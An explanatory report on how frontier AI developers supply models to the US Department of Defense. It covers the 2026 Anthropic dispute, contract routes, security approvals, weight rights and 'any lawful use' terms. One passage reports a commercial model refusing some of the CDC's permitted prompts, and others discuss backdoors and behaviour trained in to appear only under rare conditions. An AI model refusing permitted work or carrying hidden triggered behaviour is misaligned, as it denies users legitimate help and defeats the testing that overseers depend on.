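# Partnerships between frontier AI developers and defence ministries, and the risk of government coercion

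## What do armed forces and frontier AI developers want from each other?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and a few others. Most of their models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code and can answer questions, summarise documents, write software and, with access to other programs, carry out tasks on their own. US defence and intelligence agencies have used such models since 2024, both for everyday work and on classified networks. The largest military customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

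A company that supplies models to a defence customer is a vendor. It may sell directly or through a prime contractor, the firm that holds the government contract and brings in others as subcontractors. Vendors usually attach a usage policy, contract terms that say what the customer may not do with the model. The Pentagon now insists on a different term, "any lawful use", which leaves the law as the only limit. In 2026 that disagreement caused a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, though both stood to lose from it, and courts have split over what the government did next.

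### What the models do for a military

Armed forces use frontier AI mostly for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. It started with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Within days, another official gave a higher figure (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), so the two officials were probably not counting the same thing.

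Targeting involves far fewer people and gets most of the attention. Project Maven began in 2017, when US drones and satellites were collecting more video than analysts could watch. Its main product today, the Maven Smart System, was built by the data company Palantir and puts imagery, signals intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes one way a strike can run. A computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target in a live feed. An officer selects it, compares the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack and watches the result. Staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

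None of those steps strictly needs a frontier model. Detection relies on computer vision, which was in use before the chatbots. A language model lets users question the system in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. It is hard to say how much this helps. CSIS cites an anonymous official's estimate of a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a more modest role for Claude, Anthropic's model and the first from a frontier developer on the classified networks. It presents Claude as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets.

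The official evidence does not settle what role Grok played in the US strikes on Iran. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, swore in a court statement that Grok was in use within Maven, and linked it to a 96-hour period when US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran. According to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report published by Space War, Stanley credited the Maven system with the strikes, but according to *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026), he credited the chatbot. CSIS wrote that Claude had powered Maven's language features up to that spring. The government also had a reason to emphasise Grok's role, since it filed Stanley's statement to protect an xAI data centre from a lawsuit.

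The pace of the whole system is better documented. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). One early strike hit a school in Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the dead at more than 170, most of them students. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Defense One concluded that targets now arrive faster than staff can check them. That is plausible, but an outdated database entry could have led to the same strike at a slower pace.

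Other uses are less visible. As of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court also cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model first offered for defensive cybersecurity. Stanley's list of uses for Grok included military planning, predictions for logistics and supply, personnel management and medical supply lines. Maven has spread from targeting into logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

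### Why ministries buy

The Pentagon did try building its own chatbot. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network. Even at launch, the laboratory's chief information officer described it as a "critical bridge" while larger commercial tools went through security checks (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*). The Air Force closed it at the end of 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil.

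Mazol presents the change as a great improvement, saying that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, on "homebrew, bespoke models", and that 1.7 million use it now. This comparison overstates how much the commercial products added, because much of the demand existed before Gemini arrived. NIPRGPT alone had 80,000 users within three months of its release and 700,000 before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

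Speed is a stronger reason to buy models rather than build them. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who runs Pentagon research and technology, told reporters that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week", as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for vendors' newest models to reach the department within 30 days of public release, according to *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by the government software reseller Carahsoft. A ministry that trained its own model would have to keep up with that pace and would need the computers to do so. Mazol has said that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that secure computing capacity is among its biggest problems. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned,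 contractor-run data centres.

Armed forces that buy AI tools do not get everything the public gets. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil could not access an inbox or build agents the way the official wanted.

### From the Maven protest to the return

For several years the best-known AI companies wanted little to do with military work. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, and in 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter demanding that it leave. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and within days it published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Palantir took over the work, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion.

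Several frontier AI developers lifted or loosened their bans on military use in 2024 and 2025. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the uses its policy forbids, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. That November Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, and Palantir and Anthropic announced that Claude would be available on classified networks. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security. By the end of that summer the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

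By the time of the 2026 dispute, these companies had already decided to serve the military. Anthropic, later the holdout, had been the first onto the classified networks and had already agreed to give up most of its usage restrictions. It refused to give up its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

### What vendors gain, and who needs whom

Money is the obvious attraction for developers, though the direct sums are modest. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The business that government approval opens up is worth more. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and the company then received the highest cloud-security certifications for unclassified government work. Prime contractors could build Claude into their own products for the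 government, and a separate agreement made it available to all three branches of the federal government.

Vendors also gain access to senior officials. Anthropic briefed some of them on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed collaboration on the model with the White House in April 2026, while the lawsuit was under way. xAI got more tangible help, of a kind few customers can give a supplier. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre near Memphis. The Justice Department stepped in on the company's side and argued that the suit threatened national security because the military relied on Grok.

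A developer's standing with other customers is harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from a case where the government turned against a developer. When this happened to Anthropic, more than a hundred of its business customers contacted the company to ask how dealing with it might now harm them. Investors raised similar concerns. Some commercial buyers evidently pay attention to how the government treats a supplier.

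Armed forces and frontier AI developers depend on each other for different things. The state is nearly the only buyer of classified military work, and it uses clearances and certifications to decide who may sell. It can also influence a vendor's other customers, because so many large companies hold defence contracts. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". As a litigant, Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high, but even a fraction of that loss would exceed the value of the Pentagon agreement. The government's leverage over a frontier developer therefore comes mostly from powers other than its spending.

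The state needs frontier models, which very few firms can make. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, lists ways a vendor can shape military decisions without formal authority. The vendor can write restrictions into its terms or change the model in an update, and once an armed force has built its routines around the model, the possibility of withdrawal gives the vendor bargaining power. Anthropic had less scope to use updates than the general argument suggests, because it could not reach or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. But the bargaining power that came from the military's dependence was real. According to a Washington Post account relayed by The Decoder, the military kept using Claude in the Iran war in March 2026 after the president had ordered agencies to stop, because it had become too important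 to remove.

Michael has called it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model". By 10 September, a little over six months after the break, he estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors. That is quick for procurement, but six months is a long time during a war. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have all agreed to supply classified networks, so no single company is likely to hold Anthropic's old position again soon, although the Pentagon still has to choose from the same few suppliers.

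### When hard bargaining becomes coercion

A government coerces a vendor when it threatens harm beyond the loss of the deal to make the vendor accept its terms. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. That was hard bargaining, since a buyer may take its business elsewhere. Hegseth then said that unless the company accepted "all lawful uses" within three days, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger government systems, and would stop it from working with any other agency or with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. This was coercion because it threatened Anthropic's business with other customers.

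The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard modern analysis of coercion in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, one party coerces another when it credibly threatens to make an action less desirable in order to prevent it, and the other party holds back partly because of the threat. Coercion therefore has to succeed, and because Anthropic refused, Nozick would call the February ultimatum attempted coercion. The distinction matters little for judging a government's conduct, since the same threat might work on the next company.

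Telling a threat from an offer is harder. "Accept our terms or we will not buy" and "accept our terms or we will ruin you" have the same grammatical form. The difference depends on the baseline, which is the situation the vendor should compare with what happens if it refuses. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the vendor worse off than the baseline, and an offer otherwise. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either what someone would predict or what someone has a right to. In Nozick's own example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day offers to skip one beating in exchange for a service. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave would predict. Nearly everyone would call it a threat, though, because the slave should not be beaten at all.

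The same ambiguity arises in procurement cases. Anthropic's two disputed restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company and praised its product. But past practice alone cannot be the baseline, because even a polite refusal to renew on the old terms would then make the vendor worse off and start to look like coercion, though a vendor has no right to last year's contract. The handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's counterexample of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but they have only received a poorer offer.

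A company does have some claim to trade with willing third parties, and the February threat went further by targeting that trade. The Northern District of California found nothing in the law Hegseth invoked that would let a defence secretary order every defence contractor to stop dealing with a company. If that reading is correct, Anthropic should not have had to expect the threatened harm. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* remains the usual starting point, would also require that the target have no reasonable choice except to give in. Anthropic did refuse, and a court order limited the damage within weeks, but the company could hardly have counted on that in February.

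Between those poles, the answer depends on what one thinks the company was entitled to in the first place. No vendor has a right to a security clearance, but a company that holds one can fairly expect the government to judge it on security grounds. xAI has no right to the Justice Department's help in a pollution case, so a threat to withdraw that help would be a threat to withdraw a favour, however valuable. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth raised at the same meeting, is a harder case. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. One can argue that every American company does business subject to it, so a threat to use it within its terms would be part of the baseline.

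Hegseth, in turn, accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. By the same test of past dealings, the company was threatening nothing new, because the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for as long as it had used Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. A defence ministry can answer that past dealings are the wrong baseline, and that a state at war is entitled to expect its suppliers not to interfere in lawful military decisions.

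## How are the partnerships set up?

A frontier model can reach the Pentagon by several routes at once, each with its own contract. By the autumn of 2025, Anthropic had a research agreement with the Pentagon's AI office and a one-dollar deal covering the whole federal government, and its models were part of software that Palantir sold to the armed forces. Ending one of these arrangements would have left the other two in place.

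### Research agreements with high ceilings

Most Pentagon contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement, which prescribe standard clauses on matters from accounting to disputes. The frontier developers' best-known deals are instead "other transactions", binding agreements that fall outside most of those rules. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes other transactions for prototypes as a flexible way to fund research and new technology.

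An office publishes a call for proposals, picks one or more companies and signs an agreement with a ceiling, the most it may spend. It then commits, or "obligates", the money in instalments. If the prototype works, the office can give the same company a production contract without a new competition, and that contract may be worth far more than the prototype. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists an example from each stage. One is OpenAI's prototype agreement. The other is a contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners, which Booz Allen Hamilton won without competition under the exception for follow-ons to prototypes.

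Leaving out the standard clauses also affects whether a developer must keep working during a dispute. An ordinary defence contractor must continue while its dispute with the government is pending. The lawyer Roland Trope points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that commercial contracts seldom impose this duty, and that other transactions need not contain any of the clauses the regulations require in ordinary defence contracts. A developer with a prototype agreement therefore has to keep working only if the agreement says so.

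In summer 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) made the four awards of up to $200 million each to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks instead of answering one question. At signing, the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1 percent of the ceiling, though news coverage often treated the ceiling as the price. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, shows that the Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027 by the end of March 2026. The committed total was still about $2 million, and the agreement's potential value had risen by one dollar. HigherGov lists the same initial commitment for Anthropic. Databases lag, and some payments for classified work may never appear in them, but nothing here suggests that any developer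 depended on this money.

### Buying through someone else

The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing office, negotiates deals that many agencies can use. One was Anthropic's agreement covering all three branches of government, priced at one dollar (GSA, 2025). A vendor earns almost nothing at that price but gains users who may pay later. Central purchasing also makes a vendor easy to remove. On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA told them it was suspending all of the company's models on USAi, its shared platform. Lawfare reports that GSA has since drafted a clause that would extend the "any lawful" term to civilian purchases.

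Claude's classified work came through a different arrangement. In November 2024, Anthropic formed a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to R&D World. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through partners' platforms. Lawfare treats Claude's deployment in Palantir's Maven as separate from the $200 million agreement, so cancelling that agreement would not by itself have removed Claude from Maven.

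Anthropic's usage limits reached the Pentagon through the same chain, because the platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A defence official could therefore encounter a restriction in a contract between two companies, one of which the Pentagon was not dealing with directly.

OpenAI also sells to the government through a cloud company, AWS, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, after changing its agreement with Microsoft to allow rival clouds for national security customers. The report calls the clouds already inside federal systems a "key battleground". These clouds have approvals and customers that a newcomer would need years to get.

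### Clearances and impact levels

Before a company can see classified information, it needs a facility clearance, which covers the whole company, and its employees need their own clearances. Trope notes that applicants often need an established contractor's support, and that the wait, which was 18 months for Anthropic, can outlast the bidding for the work they want. Until a developer has a clearance, officials may be unable to tell it how they plan to use its model, so a developer with a usage policy may have to negotiate restrictions on uses it cannot be told about.

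In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology firms, announced a trial of a contract model meant to speed up security clearances for start-ups (Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*).

The software also needs approval. Civilian agencies approve it through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), whose top grade is High. The Pentagon adds its own impact levels, which grade a cloud service by the sensitivity of the data it may hold. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) and *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) explain the upper levels.

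| Impact level | Data | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information | |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified information | Claude, authorised June 2025 |
| 5 | The most sensitive unclassified information | Claude, authorised June 2025; Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil |
| 6 | Secret | Covered by the May 2026 agreements |
| 7 | Above secret (a "semi-official" label) | Covered by the May 2026 agreements |

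Level 7 is less formal than the other levels. Oracle lists the government clouds it runs as levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, then uses the names "Top Secret" and "Special Access Programs" instead of a level number, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026).

Claude Gov was in use through partners three months before Claude received its own approvals for unclassified work. The partners' platforms probably already had the approvals they needed. If so, an integrator helps a developer reach government users sooner, as well as serving as a sales channel.

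Approval takes months even for a company the Pentagon wants to work with. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the product on 9 February, and in June an OpenAI manager expected it to launch in July. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it went live on 31 August "after months of security testing". The launch came 203 days after the announcement, while the Pentagon's target for new models is 30 days. The comparison is a little unfair because the target concerns updates, this was OpenAI's first product on the portal, and the announcement date does not show when testing began. Still, a vendor's newest model could easily be a generation old by the time a service member uses it.

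On 23 October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a faster route to security accreditation for software vendors, and it plans to automate some of the testing with frontier models (Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the route with the most users and the least sensitive data. It takes data up to impact level 5, and its version of ChatGPT supports chat, files and shared projects for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that one use is filling in travel forms. All the armed services have adopted the portal. Mazol, the deputy undersecretary, has said that the Pentagon will also put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programmes.

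The Pentagon originally planned to offer Claude on the office portal as well. During talks about this in the autumn of 2025, it first told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", which began the dispute over classified warfare.

Officials' user counts need to be read with care. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, released on 1 May 2026, gives more than 1.3 million users in five months. By the start of July the figure was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Mazol's September figure may have been nearly three months old, which would account for much of the gap between it and the higher count from the same week. Counts of the AI agents that staff have built on the portal also differ. Harper cites a senior official's figure of 100,000 from the spring, while the May release gives "hundreds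 of thousands".

None of these numbers measures how much work the portal saves. The May release claims that the portal cuts many tasks "from months to days", but gives no example. Senator Elizabeth Warren also complained in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon offered the amount of use as its evidence of success (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS to put their technology on networks at levels 6 and 7. Oracle joined a few hours later. In its release, the Pentagon calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but only SpaceX (through xAI), OpenAI and Google have leading models of their own in wide use. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle matter here mainly for their clouds, and NVIDIA for its chips. Reflection, a start-up that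 NVIDIA backs, had not released a model to the public when Warren wrote in July. Michael was more precise on television, where he spoke of open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies.

The "agreements" were also at different stages. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. Three had earlier deals for classified work. xAI and OpenAI reached theirs in February, and Google's became public in late April, when the news site The Information reported that it allowed use for "any lawful government purpose" (Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*).

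The release names the companies and the networks, and gives "lawful operational use" as the condition of use. It does not give contract values, the models involved or start dates. Breaking Defense noted that it was unclear whether the Pentagon was paying the companies at all. Stanley's court statement about Grok in June is one of the few public signs of timing.

In her letter, Warren asked for the full contracts and a reply by 20 July. She also asked whether all eight companies had accepted identical wording, whether any had received terms that the Pentagon had refused to Anthropic, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection. These are good questions, because the contracts could accompany "lawful operational use" with specific limits or with none, and readers can't tell which from the phrase alone. Classified programmes need some secrecy, but publishing a clause that forbids or permits domestic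 surveillance would reveal little about an operation.

### Following one prompt

Where a model runs affects what its vendor can see and do after delivery more than the contract does. The best-documented case is Claude Gov, because Anthropic and the government fought over it in court. Suppose an analyst in early 2026 uses Maven to request a summary of a week's intelligence reports on one port.

The question first reaches Palantir's software. Systems of this kind usually look up the relevant records, add their own instructions and send everything to a model, so the software handles the question in readable form. Whether any Palantir employee can read it depends on clearances and the Pentagon's access rules. Palantir can affect the answer because it writes the instructions around the question and builds the connection to the model, but it cannot alter Claude itself. Palantir could also switch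 the feature off, though doing so during a dispute would probably breach a standard defence contract.

The package then goes to a server in a secure cloud that stores a copy of Claude Gov. The cloud company runs the machines, so it could stop them, and an administrator with enough access could in principle read what passes through. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also work together to test each new Claude model before it is used in operations. The testers give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the results with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

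The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Answering the analyst's question does not change them, so the model does not learn from the exchange. According to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed or unrebutted, Anthropic cannot see the prompt or access, alter or shut down the deployed model. A monitoring component gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The company would have no technical means of noticing if the analyst's request broke the usage policy.

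The answer goes back to the analyst through Palantir's software. The Pentagon ultimately decides whether the arrangement continues. On 5 March 2026, its chief information officer ordered that Anthropic's products be removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

Anthropic's influence therefore comes almost entirely before delivery. It decides how to train the model, and any reluctance it trains in stays in the weights. It also decides whether to supply a successor, because each update to Claude is a whole new model that replaces the old one. The public version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The government later cited this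 incident against the company, but it shows little about Claude Gov, which is a different model.

Michael's memorandum justifying the supply chain risk designation described Anthropic as a much more powerful vendor. It warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that the model might contain backdoors, and that it could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The California court found nothing in the government's record to explain how any of this would work. The government backed away from the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Much of the technical evidence came from Anthropic's own witnesses, who had an obvious interest in the case. But the Pentagon ran the systems and had tested the models, so it was well placed to contradict the witnesses and did not do so.

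A version of Michael's worry is still valid. Testers can check only the prompts they think of, and a developer could in principle train in behaviour that appears under rare conditions. This is a problem with every model whose inner workings nobody can fully read, including those that replaced Claude. "Drift" can also sensibly mean that a fixed model gets worse at its job without any tampering because the world changes, as when an enemy adopts equipment that was not in the training data.

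Vendors also differ in how much access to and control over their deployed models they have. Gemini for Government is a Google Cloud product, so Google both trains the model and runs the cloud business behind it. How much its AI staff can see therefore depends on the company's internal barriers and the Pentagon's rules. A developer that served a model from its own computers could replace it overnight. The findings on Claude Gov describe one arrangement, which the government could also require of other vendors.

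### Weights, data and the cost of leaving

The Pentagon learned about dependence on suppliers from buying aircraft. Trope cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the Air Force wanted to maintain the C-17 transport plane at its own depots but had never acquired the rights to the technical data. Some subcontractors then declined to provide the data. The auditors advised securing such rights early, when a buyer has the most bargaining power.

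*DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition* lists the standard grades of defence licence, including unlimited, government purpose and restricted rights. Unlimited rights let the government use and share material as it likes. Government purpose rights let it pass the material to other contractors, but only for government work. Restricted rights, which apply to privately funded software, allow little beyond running the program. The government's claim generally grows with its share of the development costs. Developers pay for frontier models with private money, so the Pentagon starts with a weak claim to the weights, and a $2 million prototype payment hardly strengthens it. Under an "other transaction" agreement, the two sides can negotiate different terms.

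The rights matter most when the Pentagon wants to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as military reports. The Pentagon may own the reports and perhaps the changes they produced, but those changes are of little use without the vendor's original weights. If the vendor withdraws its licence, the Pentagon keeps the reports but has to start again with another company's model. Vincent described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models in September 2026, so the work lost this way is likely to grow.

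The Pentagon recognised the problem in August 2025 in its own guidance, a supplement on intellectual property for AI programmes. The possible aims it lists include support "without contractor dependence or vendor lock", retraining on new data, and modification by the government or outside partners. Trope counts nine references to retraining in the supplement's 15 pages and notes that it never specifies who would do the retraining. The Pentagon also states in the supplement that access to the weights determines the ability to "modify the model's behavior". Trope takes this as a sign that the Pentagon wants to be able to train a vendor's restrictions away, and gives the example of a reconnaissance model that the military retrains to pick targets for an armed drone.

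That goes further than the text requires. A military has routine reasons to retrain a model, such as new equipment, vocabulary or languages. But a contract that grants retraining rights for those reasons may also permit retraining for the drone, unless it excludes that use. Developers guard their weights more closely than almost anything else they own, and Trope expects some not to bid if they would have to hand over control.

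When a vendor sells its model as a service, it keeps the weights, and the Pentagon can use the model but can't repair or retrain it. With open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, no vendor can take back a copy the Pentagon already has, and depending on the licence, the Pentagon can retrain it without asking anyone. This may be part of the appeal of a company like Reflection, since Michael called open source "a new effort" for the department. The Pentagon would still have to find computers to run these models, and computers are already scarce. Harper reports that Stanley has called for models that are the right size for their tasks and cost less to run.

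The move away from Claude is the only large test so far of how hard it is for a military to switch models. The March order set a deadline of about 1 September. About a tenth of the classified work had still not moved by then, and officials expected to finish by October. A court had blocked the government's measures in late March, so the original deadline may no longer have been binding. A delay of a few weeks, in wartime, suggests that a military can replace a frontier model with some difficulty.

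Part of the reason may be technical. Every update to Claude was already a full replacement that needed fresh testing, so the Pentagon would have had to do some of the work of switching even if it had kept Claude. Changing developers also means redoing the instructions, habits and tuned versions that people build around one model's quirks.

In a May release, the Pentagon promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Having several interchangeable models makes it less dependent on any one developer, but does less to reduce its dependence on the companies that supply the systems the models run in. Grok, for example, was deployed inside Maven, which still belongs to Palantir.

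## Who should decide what the military may do with a model?

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum requiring standard "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services (Department of War, 2026). He gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add it.

Near the end of the memorandum, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. The "any lawful use" term covers only the usage policy, which is text that lawyers can delete. Tuning is part of the model itself, so a vendor could sign the term and still deliver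 a model that declines some lawful requests.

Hegseth did not supply the wording, and the public versions differ slightly. OpenAI's is "all lawful purposes" and Google's is "any lawful government purpose". The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that such explicit language is unusual in defence contracts and that Anthropic's original contract had none. That is plausible, since truck manufacturers rarely try to restrict where an army drives their trucks. Software companies commonly set usage policies, and the Pentagon wanted a term that would remove them.

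### A milder rule for civilian agencies

On 6 March GSA proposed a similar term for civilian contracts. The law firm Baker Botts quotes the draft, under which a contractor would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA also went further than Hegseth by adding that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Baker Botts read this as covering filters and standing instructions but not requiring vendors to retrain the model. It also saw a conflict with the draft's demand for truthful answers, because vendors build in many refusals for subjects on which the model cannot answer reliably.

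After industry objected, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a new draft on 17 June without either provision (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The licence would now cover only the purposes set out in each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). But contractors would have to "ensure" that a model follows "unbiased AI principles", whereas the March draft required only commercial efforts, and the government could test models unannounced against its own benchmarks. A vendor could therefore still lose a contract over a refusal that officials judged ideological. The draft was open for comment until 3 August and was not binding at that stage.

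GSA's retreat shows that one part of the government was willing to buy frontier models on narrower terms. Civilian agencies do not fight wars, though, so the retreat does not show that the Pentagon was wrong to insist.

### What each vendor agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the fullest public wording of a company's limits, quoting several clauses. Anthropic's limits appear in the California court's order. The Information reported Google's, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* and Tom's Hardware repeat parts of its report.

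Much less is public about xAI, beyond the "lawful operational use" wording of the May announcement. The Intercept sued for the contract papers of four vendors and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). More may come out, since in September the outlet was still waiting for the classified-network contracts of every vendor except OpenAI.

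| Vendor | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control of filters once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms before the break) | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | None |
| OpenAI (published February and March 2026) | Model will not "independently direct" them where law or policy "requires human control" | Not "intentionally used" for it, including through bought personal data | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
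| Google (reported April 2026) | Not "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Model "should not" serve domestic mass surveillance | Google adjusts settings at the government's request |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Anthropic's two prohibitions go beyond the law. The Pentagon could not use Claude in an autonomous weapon under them, even if government lawyers had approved the weapon. The prohibitions are as binding as any other contract term, but their short wording leaves room for argument. For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is in some sense in control, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is autonomous warfare.

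OpenAI published a longer text that forbids less. Its weapons clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it has no effect where no such rule exists. Another sentence rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act, from 1878, restricts the use of the army as police, and the Pentagon has to obey it anyway. But because the contract restates the law, the government would also be in breach of contract if it broke the law with OpenAI's model, and OpenAI could end the deal.

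The surveillance terms are stronger because of two sentences that OpenAI and the Pentagon added on 2 March. They rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Since such purchases may well be legal, this looks like a real limit. But the first sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and both cover only intentional acts. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the caveat about intent was "the get out of jail free card". For example, an analyst studying a foreign network might unintentionally collect the records of thousands of Americans, though any workable rule needs some allowance for accidents.

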